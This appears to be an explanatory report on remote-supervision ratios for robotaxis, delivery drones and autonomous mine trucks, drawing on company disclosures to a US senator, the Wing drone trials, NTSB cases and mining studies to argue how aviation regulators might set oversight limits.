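# Remote supervision ratios in robotaxis, mines, railways and air traffic control as precedents for aviation

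## What a supervision ratio counts and why aviation looks for precedents

A supervision ratio is the number of vehicles per person on duty. Aviation had little use for the term while every aircraft carried its own pilot. Many uncrewed aircraft, or drones, now take off, fly a route and land under automatic control. The companies that fly them and the regulators who license the flying now need to know whether one person on the ground could look after five, twenty or two hundred of them.

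In the United States, one person may still pilot only one small commercial drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), an engineering paper that deals in part with the supervision of aircraft teams. The limit applies even when the flights are automated, according to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the law firm Rupprecht Law reproduces. A company may run several flights at once, but each aircraft needs its own remote pilot. The FAA has proposed a new rule, Part 108, that would let one person oversee several aircraft on routine flights beyond that person's sight. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

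Evidence from aviation itself is thin, partly because of the one-pilot rule. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) describes a "chicken-or-egg reality" in which the agency needs data from real operations to write reasonable rules, but new kinds of operation have to wait for those rules. People therefore look elsewhere for precedents. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who help driverless cars out of difficulty. Mines run fleets of driverless haul trucks from a control room, some metro lines run trains with no staff on board, and air traffic controllers have handled many aircraft at once for generations. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Part 108 could in turn become a model for other autonomous systems.

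In all of these industries, one person oversees many vehicles, but these supervisors do quite different work, which makes it a problem to cite the industries as precedents.

### Four jobs behind one number

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. That person also has to notice trouble throughout the drive, so the ratio during the drive is one to one, however many vehicles the company owns. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a connection delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The senator's staff questioned seven American companies, and Tesla answered that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Nearly all the companies stressed that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

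Those people mostly provide remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice and the vehicle's own system keeps control. Typically the car meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a confusing road layout, and sends a request. A person looks at the situation and answers, perhaps by approving a course of action. High ratios are possible because the software has to detect trouble, so nobody has to watch a car that has not asked for help. This is also the arrangement's main weakness, because if the software fails to detect that the car is in difficulty, it sends no request and nobody checks on the car.

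A remote assistant's mistake can also affect how a vehicle behaves when the vehicle's software keeps control. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its driving system can reject a remote suggestion. But the office's report also describes a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, while the software was driving the whole time.

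In continuous monitoring, a person watches the vehicles and must notice trouble without being prompted. Automation usually does the driving or flying, and the person can step in. Unlike a remote assistant, who has nothing to do between requests, a monitor must keep watching when nothing is happening, and may find quiet periods harder than busy ones.

Dispatch and traffic management cover where each vehicle goes, when, and how vehicles stay apart. An air traffic controller instructs aircraft but does not fly them. The controller must notice when two flights are converging but has no duty to notice a failing engine, because the crew on board will do that. When a controller handles a dozen airliners, a dozen flight crews do the rest of the work. Anyone who cites controllers as proof that one person can manage a dozen uncrewed aircraft should explain who or what would replace those crews.

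In practice, one employee often does more than one of these jobs. A Tesla employee, for example, may advise one car and drive the next. The ratio a company achieves in remote assistance doesn't indicate how many vehicles the same employee could drive or watch.

### What the supervisor of uncrewed aircraft does

The work of remote supervision is best documented in drone delivery. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes six pilots from the delivery company Wing working hour-long shifts in the company's own simulator. Wing was a partner in the study, which matters more for its conclusions than for its description of the job. Each pilot had two monitors. One showed the drones in flight, with a weather report in the corner. The other had a chat window but mostly showed nearby crewed aircraft, using the position signals those aircraft broadcast. The drones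 took off, delivered, returned and landed automatically. The pilots had to monitor the whole operation, look for helicopters or light aircraft that might come too close, and pause the operation if conditions required it. They looked at the display of crewed traffic more than at anything else, including their own drones.

Of the four jobs, this is continuous monitoring with some traffic management, and nobody steers the aircraft. The pilot's strongest tool is the pause, which applies to the whole operation and stops new aircraft from setting out. Pilots still have to notice when a pause is needed, however. When the researchers changed the weather report to one that called for a pause, some pilots were slow to see it, and a few had still not paused when the next questions appeared on their screens minutes later.

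Under the proposed Part 108, this person would be a flight coordinator. The coordinator would issue high-level commands through automated systems, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the public comments. Some commenters objected that this removes the last safeguard, a skilled pilot who can take the controls. In effect, they want remote driving to be the fallback for monitoring. If they are right, a supervisor of many aircraft needs a plan for the others while flying one of them.

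When the radio or network connection between aircraft and supervisor fails, known as lost link, the supervisor can no longer command the aircraft. It has to follow a preloaded procedure to continue the route, hold, return to base or land. The supervisor must work out where it should be heading, keep other traffic out of its way, warn air traffic control where the airspace requires it, hold back further launches and try to restore the connection. If the aircraft comes down somewhere unplanned, somebody must go and find it. This work arrives suddenly, while the rest of the fleet still needs watching. The Wing trials included encounters with crewed aircraft and bad weather but no lost link, so their generally normal workload readings do not cover this case.

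Robotaxis can handle the same failure more easily. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will typically pull off to the side of the road. This is a safe state, meaning one the vehicle can hold without human help (the road industry calls it a minimal risk condition). A drone cannot hold such a state in the air indefinitely, because it keeps using energy until it lands.

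### Which vehicles and which people

Even for a single job in a single room, the ratio depends on what is counted. The Wing study shows how much the figures can vary, because it recorded several counts for the same shifts. Each row below describes one pilot's responsibility in one version of the trial. A "nest" is a base from which the drones fly, and the "setting" is the simulator's limit on how many drones one pilot may have in flight.

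| Trial | Drones in the fleet | Ratio setting | Average number in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nests, light traffic | 120 | 45 | 27 |
| 24 nests, light traffic | 446 | 35 | 31 |
| 24 nests, heavy traffic | 446 | 200 | 76 |

Between the first row and the second, the fleet per pilot nearly quadruples, but the number of aircraft in the air rises by only about three. The ratio in the heavy-traffic trial could accurately be reported as 446 to 1, 200 to 1 or 76 to 1. The 200 was the permitted maximum, and the number in flight never went above 96. The workload also varied under identical parameters, averaging about 90 aircraft in the first week of the experiment and 62 in the second. Adams and colleagues could not find out why.

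For most safety purposes, the number of vehicles moving is a better count than fleet size, since a drone on its charger rarely needs attention. Fleet size still matters if the whole fleet might launch at once. Regulations can add a third count. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a summary of the proposed Part 108, lists a cap of ten "active aircraft" for agricultural permits. This cap could easily be mistaken for a supervision ratio, but it limits the size of a company's operation, not how many aircraft each person may supervise.

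The count of people can vary just as much, depending on who is included. Suppose a company staffs one desk day and night, with one person at a time covering 20 vehicles. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each the desk needs a little over four employees, plus cover for holidays and illness. The company can correctly report 20 vehicles per person on duty or fewer than five per person employed. The on-duty figure matters for safety at a given moment, and the employment figure matters for the wage bill. Comparing one industry's on-duty figure with another's employment figure will introduce an error of a factor of four or more.

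A supervision ratio also depends on whether it counts people who are not at the desk. Wing's pilots normally talk to staff at the nests, but the experiment removed that duty. Robotaxi companies may send someone to fetch a stuck car. Part 108 would require an operations supervisor with overall responsibility as well as any flight coordinators. In a hypothetical operation with 100 aircraft in flight, two coordinators, one supervisor and seven ground crew, the ratio is 50 to 1 if only the coordinators count and 10 to 1 if everybody does. An operation can raise its reported ratio, without saving any labour, by moving work to people who aren't counted.

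The meaning of a supervision ratio also depends on how vehicles are assigned. Some operations assign each person a fixed set of vehicles, so 20 to 1 means that each person has 20 specific vehicles. Others pool their staff and send requests from the whole fleet to any qualified person who is free. In a pool, 20 to 1 is only the number of vehicles divided by the number of people, and each person handles at most one vehicle at a time.

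### From vehicles to work: the offered load

For pooled staffing a more useful figure than the ratio is the offered load, the average number of requests in progress at once:

offered load = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

Take an invented fleet of 100 vehicles, each of which needs help once every two hours, with three minutes of a person's time per request. Three minutes is 0.05 hours, so the load is 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5. On average, two and a half requests are in progress. (The count of vehicles has to match the rate: if the rate is per hour of driving, only the vehicles on the road go into the sum.)

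This fleet needs more than two or three people. Its 50 requests an hour make 150 minutes of work. Two people can supply at most 120 minutes, so they fall behind by ten requests every hour. Three can supply 180, but requests do not arrive evenly. If each vehicle's requests come at random and independently of the others', and enough staff are present to take each one at once, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 2.5, more than three requests are open about 24 percent of the time, and more than five about 4 percent. A company that wants to cover every open request 96 percent of the time therefore needs five people on duty, plus cover for breaks. That is 20 vehicles per person on duty, compared with 40 if the company staffed only for the average.

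The number of spare staff needed depends on how long a vehicle can safely wait for help. It also depends on the assumption that vehicles get into difficulty independently, which does not hold when a storm or a network failure affects many of them at once.

The number of vehicles is only one of three factors, and the other two can outweigh it. A fleet of 200 whose vehicles request help half as often produces the same load of 2.5, so the ratio can double without adding work. The work can also double while the ratio stays the same, for instance if a software update makes the cars more cautious and doubles their requests for help. Adams and colleagues similarly think that, for highly automated drones, features of the task are likely to predict human performance better than the ratio does. Without the request rate, an outsider can't tell from a published ratio whether a robotaxi company has ample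 staff or very few. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in.

The formula measures only work that arrives as requests, a limit that matters particularly in aviation. The Wing pilots' main activity was looking out for crewed aircraft, which they did without requests from the drones, so a calculation based on those requests would have counted most of their hour as idle.

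### Four views of what makes a high ratio acceptable

Each industry that aviation cites supports a different explanation of why one person can safely oversee many vehicles. Robotaxis support the view that a high ratio is acceptable when vehicles can detect their own difficulties, stop somewhere safe and request help. On this view, the number of requests matters much more than the number of vehicles per person. Mines support the view that safety comes from controlling the surroundings. Driverless trucks run in an autonomous zone where the mine controls the entry of people and other vehicles, which keeps the surroundings simple enough for a small control room. Railways control movement more tightly still. The track fixes where each train can go and signalling keeps trains apart, so staff in the operations control centre supervise the line more than the trains. Air traffic control supports the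 view that workload limits how many vehicles one person can oversee. The number of aircraft one controller can handle varies with the traffic and the weather, and the system has to be able to hold traffic back as the controller nears that limit.

The argument against all of these precedents is that flight is too different for any of them to apply. An aircraft cannot pull over, and a low-altitude drone shares its airspace with people who may not know it is there.

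The disagreement depends on a few questions, most of which can be answered in principle. Can the vehicle wait for help, and for how long? Do vehicles get into difficulty one at a time, or does the same event affect many at once? How many vehicles can a person watch before noticing less, given that too little activity may be as much of a problem as too much? People who agree on the answers can still disagree about whether the law should set a ratio or require each operator to show that its own ratio is safe.

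## Help on request: how Cruise and Waymo staff remote assistance

The case for high supervision ratios in remote assistance starts with the fact that a robotaxi in difficulty on a city street can usually stop and wait. The software drives the whole time, so an assistant never has to save a car that is about to hit something. As the software improves, each car needs help less often, so a company can add cars faster than it adds staff.

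Supporters of this view do not necessarily want to get rid of the staff. GM Authority (2022) reported that Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, saw no reason to do so because having a person on call gave his customers peace of mind.

### One request at Waymo

The fullest description of the procedure comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose head of operations wrote it in February 2026 in reply to questions from Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator's office published a single file containing the replies of all seven companies it had questioned. The file opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the reply from a driverless-truck company.

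The driving software requests help when it encounters an ambiguous situation. It may do so even when it could confidently carry on, because an early request has little downside. The system then looks for a free agent certified for that type of request. Some requests only involve checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Agents have to pass a test for each type before they handle it live.

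While the agent looks at the scene, the car stays under its own control and keeps working on the problem. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. When an agent does answer, the advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including transmission. The car's software compares the advice with current sensor data and can reject it or wait. In one case Waymo filmed, an agent suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. After sending the advice, the agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car. Tired agents can log out, and the system passes their work to someone else.

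Nobody in this sequence follows a particular car. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers for that reason in its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day as the letter.

Waymo's most experienced assistants work in a separate group, the Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. These jobs can presumably take much longer than suggesting a path, so it helps to keep them away from the people who answer short requests. Waymo has given specially trained members of the team a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, they can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. As of February 2026, nobody had used the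 tool outside training.

Waymo cites an audit and its crash record as evidence that the arrangement is safe. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited it in 2025, spent several days at one of the sites and, by Waymo's account, found that the work met the industry's best practice for remote assistance. That best practice covers matters such as training and the line between assistance and driving, so the audit doesn't show how many cars per agent would be too many. Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas.

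The crash record is the more relevant of the two because it measures the robotaxi and its remote assistant together. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that they should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. But the figure comes from Waymo. The company also kept its staffing confidential while the miles accumulated, so an outsider cannot connect the record to any particular ratio.

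### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

In November 2023, Cruise published the kind of remote assistance figures that Waymo does not publish. It did so under pressure, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and the company had grounded its driverless fleet. The figures are now historical, since General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

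Vogt wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban environments. A spokesperson added that a car started a session every four to five miles and that Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* gives the same figures. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* relays a CNBC report that staff answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds.

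These figures are enough to calculate the offered load, which is the average number of sessions in progress per agent. The share of driving time spent in a session already reflects both how often a car needs help and how long the help takes. Fifteen cars per agent at 2 percent give a load of 0.3, and twenty cars at 4 percent give 0.8.

Cruise gave no average speed, but if its cars averaged 15 miles per hour, each one started a session every 16 to 20 minutes, and a session lasted between 20 and 50 seconds. One agent's share of the fleet would then have produced 45 to 75 sessions an hour, or about one a minute.

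In a small team, requests would often have to wait at a load of 0.8, even though each agent is free a fifth of the time. Suppose ten agents share requests that arrive at random and vary widely in length, as assumed in the Erlang C formula that call centres use. At 0.8 per agent, about 41 percent of requests would arrive while all ten agents were busy, compared with about one in a thousand at 0.3. A team of roughly that size could not have answered 98 percent of sessions within three seconds while working near the top of the range, unless the cars were resolving many sessions before a person did any work.

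Vogt said this happened often. The cars requested help before they were sure they needed it, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. He also said that Cruise overstaffed on purpose because a small fleet must handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet could manage with fewer assistants per car. The formula supports that last claim. With a hundred agents instead of ten, at the same 0.8 per agent, only about 2 percent of requests would arrive when every agent was busy. The gain shrinks or disappears when, for example, a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a city.

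#### The 1.5 workers per car

The number most people remember from that month, however, is the New York Times's report that Cruise supported its cars with 1.5 workers per vehicle. Some readers took these workers to be remote operators. Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, wrote of "1.5 external operators for every vehicle", though he cautioned that the reporting might not be right. On that reading, each robotaxi needed more people to operate it than an ordinary taxi, which has one driver at a time.

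Vogt replied that he believed the figure included the people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. He had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic is consistent with his explanation. Cruise's assistants worked four ten-hour days a week in a room staffed day and night, according to Mathews's (2024) Fortune article, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*. Keeping one seat filled all week therefore takes a little over four assistants. At one seat per 15 to 20 cars, Cruise would have employed between 0.2 and 0.3 remote assistants per car, before allowing for holidays and illness. That leaves more than one worker per car who must have been doing other work.

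Mathews also describes assistants in the same control room watching over test cars with human drivers and alerting a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or blinked too slowly. The ratio for driverless cars leaves out this continuous monitoring, although the same staff did it.

Cruise's figures do not show the steady fall in requests for help that supporters of high ratios expect. According to GM Authority, Cruise's cars relied on humans for less than 1 percent of driving time in September 2022. Fourteen months later, the company put the figure at 2 to 4 percent. Cruise may have counted differently or restricted the later figure to harder streets. It had also expanded quickly in between. The average car can need more help even as the software improves, if the company keeps sending its cars to places where driving is harder.

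### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo disclosed a newer ratio in February 2026, but with much less detail about the work behind it. According to Waymo, about 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. The company had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

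| What is counted | Calculation | Per agent on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the fleet | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
| Miles driven per hour of an agent's time | 4,000,000 ÷ (70 × 168) | 340 |
| Vehicles moving, at an assumed 15 mph | 340 ÷ 15 | 23 |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed speed. It would be 34 vehicles at 10 miles per hour and 17 at 20 miles per hour. All three rows are averages over a whole week. More people take taxis on a Friday evening than at four in the morning, so unless Waymo schedules its staff to match demand, the ratio is higher than average in the evening and lower in the early morning.

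Waymo has 23 moving vehicles per remote assistant, slightly more than Cruise's 15 to 20. This comparison is fairer than one using Waymo's fleet ratio of 43, because Cruise's figure referred to driverless cars on the road. The gap is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because Waymo's 70 assistants include the people who handle collisions, while Cruise's ratio apparently left out its separate incident team.

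The staffing level also limits how much help Waymo's cars can get. If an agent handles one request at a time, 340 miles per agent-hour leaves at most 10.6 seconds of human attention per mile. At 15 miles per hour a mile takes four minutes, so the cars can receive human attention for at most 4.4 percent of their driving time. The true share must be well below that for an agent to be free when a request arrives. The public figures are consistent with either 2 percent or 0.1 percent.

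In the same letter that gives totals of 70 agents and over 3,000 vehicles, Waymo declines to share its operator-to-vehicle ratios, calling them confidential business information. Anyone can calculate an overall ratio from those totals, but a company's internal rules may set different ratios for different cities, hours and types of request, and those would show how close it runs to its limits.

The number of cars has since grown. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, without disclosing exact fleet sizes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents. If it still had 70 on duty, each would cover about 64 cars. If it had kept to 43 cars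 per agent, it would need about 105 agents. Nobody outside the company can tell which estimate is closer, so the ratio of 1 to 43 is best cited with its date.

### Why nobody publishes the rate

The seven companies gave the senator different reasons for withholding their request rates. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that companies measure sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material because its cars resolve most requests alone. It also argued that the data would show competitors how its engineering is progressing.

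Waymo is right that a count of requests exaggerates the human contribution. Publishing the share of driving time in which a person is working on a request would correct this. Cruise published a similar figure, which made the staffing calculation possible. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sees the companies' silence as a reason to doubt that their cars are as autonomous as they claim. The blog post *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that a few requests an hour look bad but are not a safety problem and do not ruin the business. The request rate alone cannot settle this argument, because it does not show whether a car that often requests help is cautious or incompetent, or whether one that never does is excellent or unaware of its mistakes.

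In 2022, about 90 percent of remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi developer, helped cars past unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 percent, after improvements in how the cars change lanes. This is good evidence that engineers can remove a whole class of requests, but Motional gave no totals, so it doesn't show that the total number of requests fell.

### Tesla and Zoox

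Tesla's remote staff work through a queue of requests, much as Waymo's do, and software decides which car they connect to. They can change a car's destination, restart its systems or move it a short distance forward or back. If everything else has failed, they may drive it slowly, starting from a standstill. Tesla argues that this clears a badly placed car without a wait for police or a field technician, but frequent remote driving would pull the achievable ratio of cars to staff down towards one to one. Tesla says such cases are rare but gives no number.

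Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tracks in real time how busy its assistants are. According to its letter, if they have too much to do, it can bring in more of them, move sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of available robotaxis means that a shortage of assistants leaves passengers waiting for a ride, which is much better than leaving cars waiting in traffic for an answer. The effect is delayed, though, because cars already carrying passengers will still need help until their trips end. Wing's drone pilots had a blunter form of this control in their pause command.

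The companies also differ in how long their assistants work. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal standard governs remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so each company sets its own limits.

### How much a slow connection matters

The senator's staff also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. The figures below are one-way delays in milliseconds, and a dash means the staff's report gives no figure.

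| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 | – |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that their connection is two-thirds slower than the domestic one. Waymo answers that the route through the network matters more than physical distance. Its American centres, for example, have the same delay even though they are more than 1,000 miles apart.

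In remote assistance, the disputed network latency is a small part of the total delay. A car moving at 15 miles per hour travels less than two metres in 250 milliseconds, but about 20 metres in the three seconds that a person might take to look and answer. If outdated information is dangerous, human reaction time adds more to the danger than network latency does. The companies respond that their cars do not depend on remote advice to avoid a collision and that many requests come from cars that have already stopped. This defence does not apply to remote driving, where every correction arrives late. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff drive cars remotely, gave the senator no latency figure.

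### When the answer is wrong

All seven companies claim that a remote assistant's mistake can do little harm because the car will not act on dangerous advice. A test of that claim came in Austin, Texas, when a Waymo car passed a school bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, case HWY26FH007).

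On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

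The senator's office wondered whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an outdated picture. Since the agent was in Michigan, Waymo's overseas staffing does not explain the error. A delay of a fraction of a second probably does not explain it either, because both the car and the bus were standing still. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

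The Austin case does show a limit to the car's check on advice. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not tell whether a bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for overruling an agent who said they were not. The check therefore protects best against advice that would cause a collision, and much less against a wrong reading of a sign, a signal or a gesture. The car was in a safe state before the answer came and would have done better without help.

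Waymo's public replies address its overall record with school buses. When it announced a software recall in December 2025, it said that an update of 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Briefly's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reports that after the NTSB opened its investigation, the company pointed out that there had been no collisions and again defended its performance.

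Later events have weakened that defence. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator began to examine whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under review came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Those violations did not necessarily involve a remote agent. The Austin case is evidence that a wrong answer can get through, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

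### When the car misjudges its own situation

Help on request also fails when the software is confident but wrong, because the car does not ask for help. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and within a week the state barred the company's cars from its freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the recent encounters with construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere. If the software did not recognise the lanes as closed, having more remote agents available would have made no difference.

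The worst accident in Cruise's history involved a misjudgement of this kind and help that came too late. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and a Cruise car then ran over her and stopped. The software classified the event as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, as a robotaxi should after a minor crash, and dragged her 20 feet.

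Cruise's remote assistants were involved within seconds, but by Mathews' account, a three-second video reached their screens only after the car had started to move again. It is unclear what they saw in it. Cruise interviewed two of the operators about a week later, then laid them off before Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to investigate, could speak to them, so the firm had to rely on another employee's notes. It also could not verify the accounts of two more witnesses. Cruise's employees did not realize that the car had dragged the woman until they reviewed the complete footage early the next morning.

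Cruise at first said publicly that another car had struck the woman and fled, which was true but omitted that its own car had then dragged her. Its head of communications defended the omission in an internal message, writing that the company had given regulators everything and owed the press nothing. California's motor vehicle department disputed that it had received everything, accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and suspended its driverless permit.

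A lower supervision ratio would not have prevented the dragging, because someone received the video almost at once. The pull-over caused the harm, although it is the manoeuvre meant to make waiting for help safe. It is only safe if the car correctly detects what is around and beneath it. Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person, according to Waymo's letter, although an alert should reach its staff in about a tenth of a second.

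The order of events was better when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car stopped in its lane and stayed there, according to the NTSB. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. A stationary car in a traffic lane is a nuisance and a modest hazard, but stopping there gave a person time to find out what had happened before the car moved again.

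## A controlled site: autonomous haul trucks in mines

A mining company decides who may enter its pit, trains those people, designs the roads and can close a road at any time, whereas a robotaxi company cannot control who else uses the street. The mining company's control is the argument for using mines as a precedent, because a truck that meets few surprises rarely needs human judgement.

Autonomous haulage is well past the trial stage. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including some that have the equipment but may still have drivers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in four countries for *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), which cites data showing only about 1,070 trucks worldwide in 2022. About two-thirds of the trucks are now in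 China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for detailed descriptions of accidents but found them only in Australia, which had 1,024 autonomous trucks in July 2025, according to the trade site Mining Technology. The detailed public evidence on accidents therefore covers a minority of the world's fleet.

### How the trucks keep apart

Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, sells one of the longest-established autonomous haulage systems. Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018) describes its two linked programs. One assigns each truck a place to load or dump and tracks every vehicle in the pit. The other drives the trucks along courses that staff lay out in advance on a digital map of the mine.

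As a truck travels, the system assigns it a stretch of road ahead, called its permission line. The line appears on a screen in every other vehicle with tracking equipment, including the water carts, graders and pickup trucks that people still drive. The system also draws a "safety bubble" around each vehicle. If a pickup crosses a truck's permission line, the truck brakes. A vehicle without tracking equipment may enter only behind an escort that has it.

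Barricades and signs keep everyone else out of the autonomous zone. A truck stops when its sensors detect an obstacle or when it loses its network connection. An emergency button in the control room and in every tracked vehicle stops all the driverless trucks at once.

None of these protections requires the mine controller to notice that two vehicles are about to collide, so the controller can spend the shift on dispatch and traffic management. This is the strongest argument that a controlled site justifies a high ratio. A manager at a Komatsu subsidiary told Equipment World that the aim was to turn the operation into "almost a conveyor belt".

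However, the protections depend on an accurate map. Mine roads move as digging progresses, so people have to keep redrawing the map and checking it against the ground.

### What the safety figures measure

The mining company Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick the most favourable figures. Its autonomous sites had about 0.27 near-collisions involving trucks per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its sites with drivers. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so other differences between Australian mines and the rest may explain part of this tenfold gap.

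This definition of a near-collision must be narrow, because at the autonomous rate a fleet of 25 trucks, each working an assumed 6,000 hours a year, would have one only about every 25 years. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) uses a broader count, covering 998 safety incidents at one Western Australian mine over about five years. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven, and driverless trucks averaged 866, only 11 percent fewer.

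Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe what appears to be the same research, at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, but report that the overall rate fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the period, a drop of more than 90 percent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they count hours differently, so citing the 90 percent figure without the 11 percent one would be misleading. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks more than it removed them. The most common hazard was drivers' lack of awareness with crewed trucks and the condition of the road with driverless ones.

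With nobody in the truck, fewer people can get hurt in an incident. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp, and one of its tyres exploded and damaged the cab, where a driver could have been killed.

These figures are good evidence that a mine can run driverless trucks at least as safely as crewed ones. They are much weaker evidence about supervision ratios, because none of them compares controllers who supervised more trucks with controllers who supervised fewer.

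### The mine controller's shift

Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, studied what mine controllers do, how the job changes when trucks become driverless, and how companies train people for it. Over six years, Chirgwin, a researcher at the University of Southern Queensland, observed seven control rooms at four Australian companies and informally interviewed more than 100 people, including controllers, managers and suppliers. She also worked as a controller for five months. She was an employee in the control rooms she observed, which gave her unusual access but means she was not fully independent. The study is better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are across the industry.

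The controllers Chirgwin observed answered radio calls, phone calls and emails, responded to alarms, updated data and watched several systems at once. In the autonomous control rooms, they had to act every few minutes, often while still busy with something else. Chirgwin combined the responsibility charts from all seven rooms and counted 232 tasks. The controller had some part in 122 of them and direct responsibility for 52, compared with 17 for the next busiest job.

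Several controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found that it made it harder. Truck drivers handle small problems themselves, and without drivers, many of those problems reach the control room. One controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick called the new workload "relentless" and contrasted the job with a crewed mine, where 40 drivers could think for themselves.

The average shift lasted 12 hours. Chirgwin often saw controllers go up to six hours without even a toilet break, and some fell asleep at their desks. Frequently nobody was available to replace them. When a controller took a break, a supervisor or another controller might cover. If two controllers have 25 trucks each and one covers for the other, the ratio rises to 50 to 1 during the break, but the published figure remains 25 to 1. Of 50 controllers interviewed, 38 reported health problems such as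 migraines and lack of sleep, though Chirgwin does not claim to have shown that the job caused them. Most controllers still said they liked the work.

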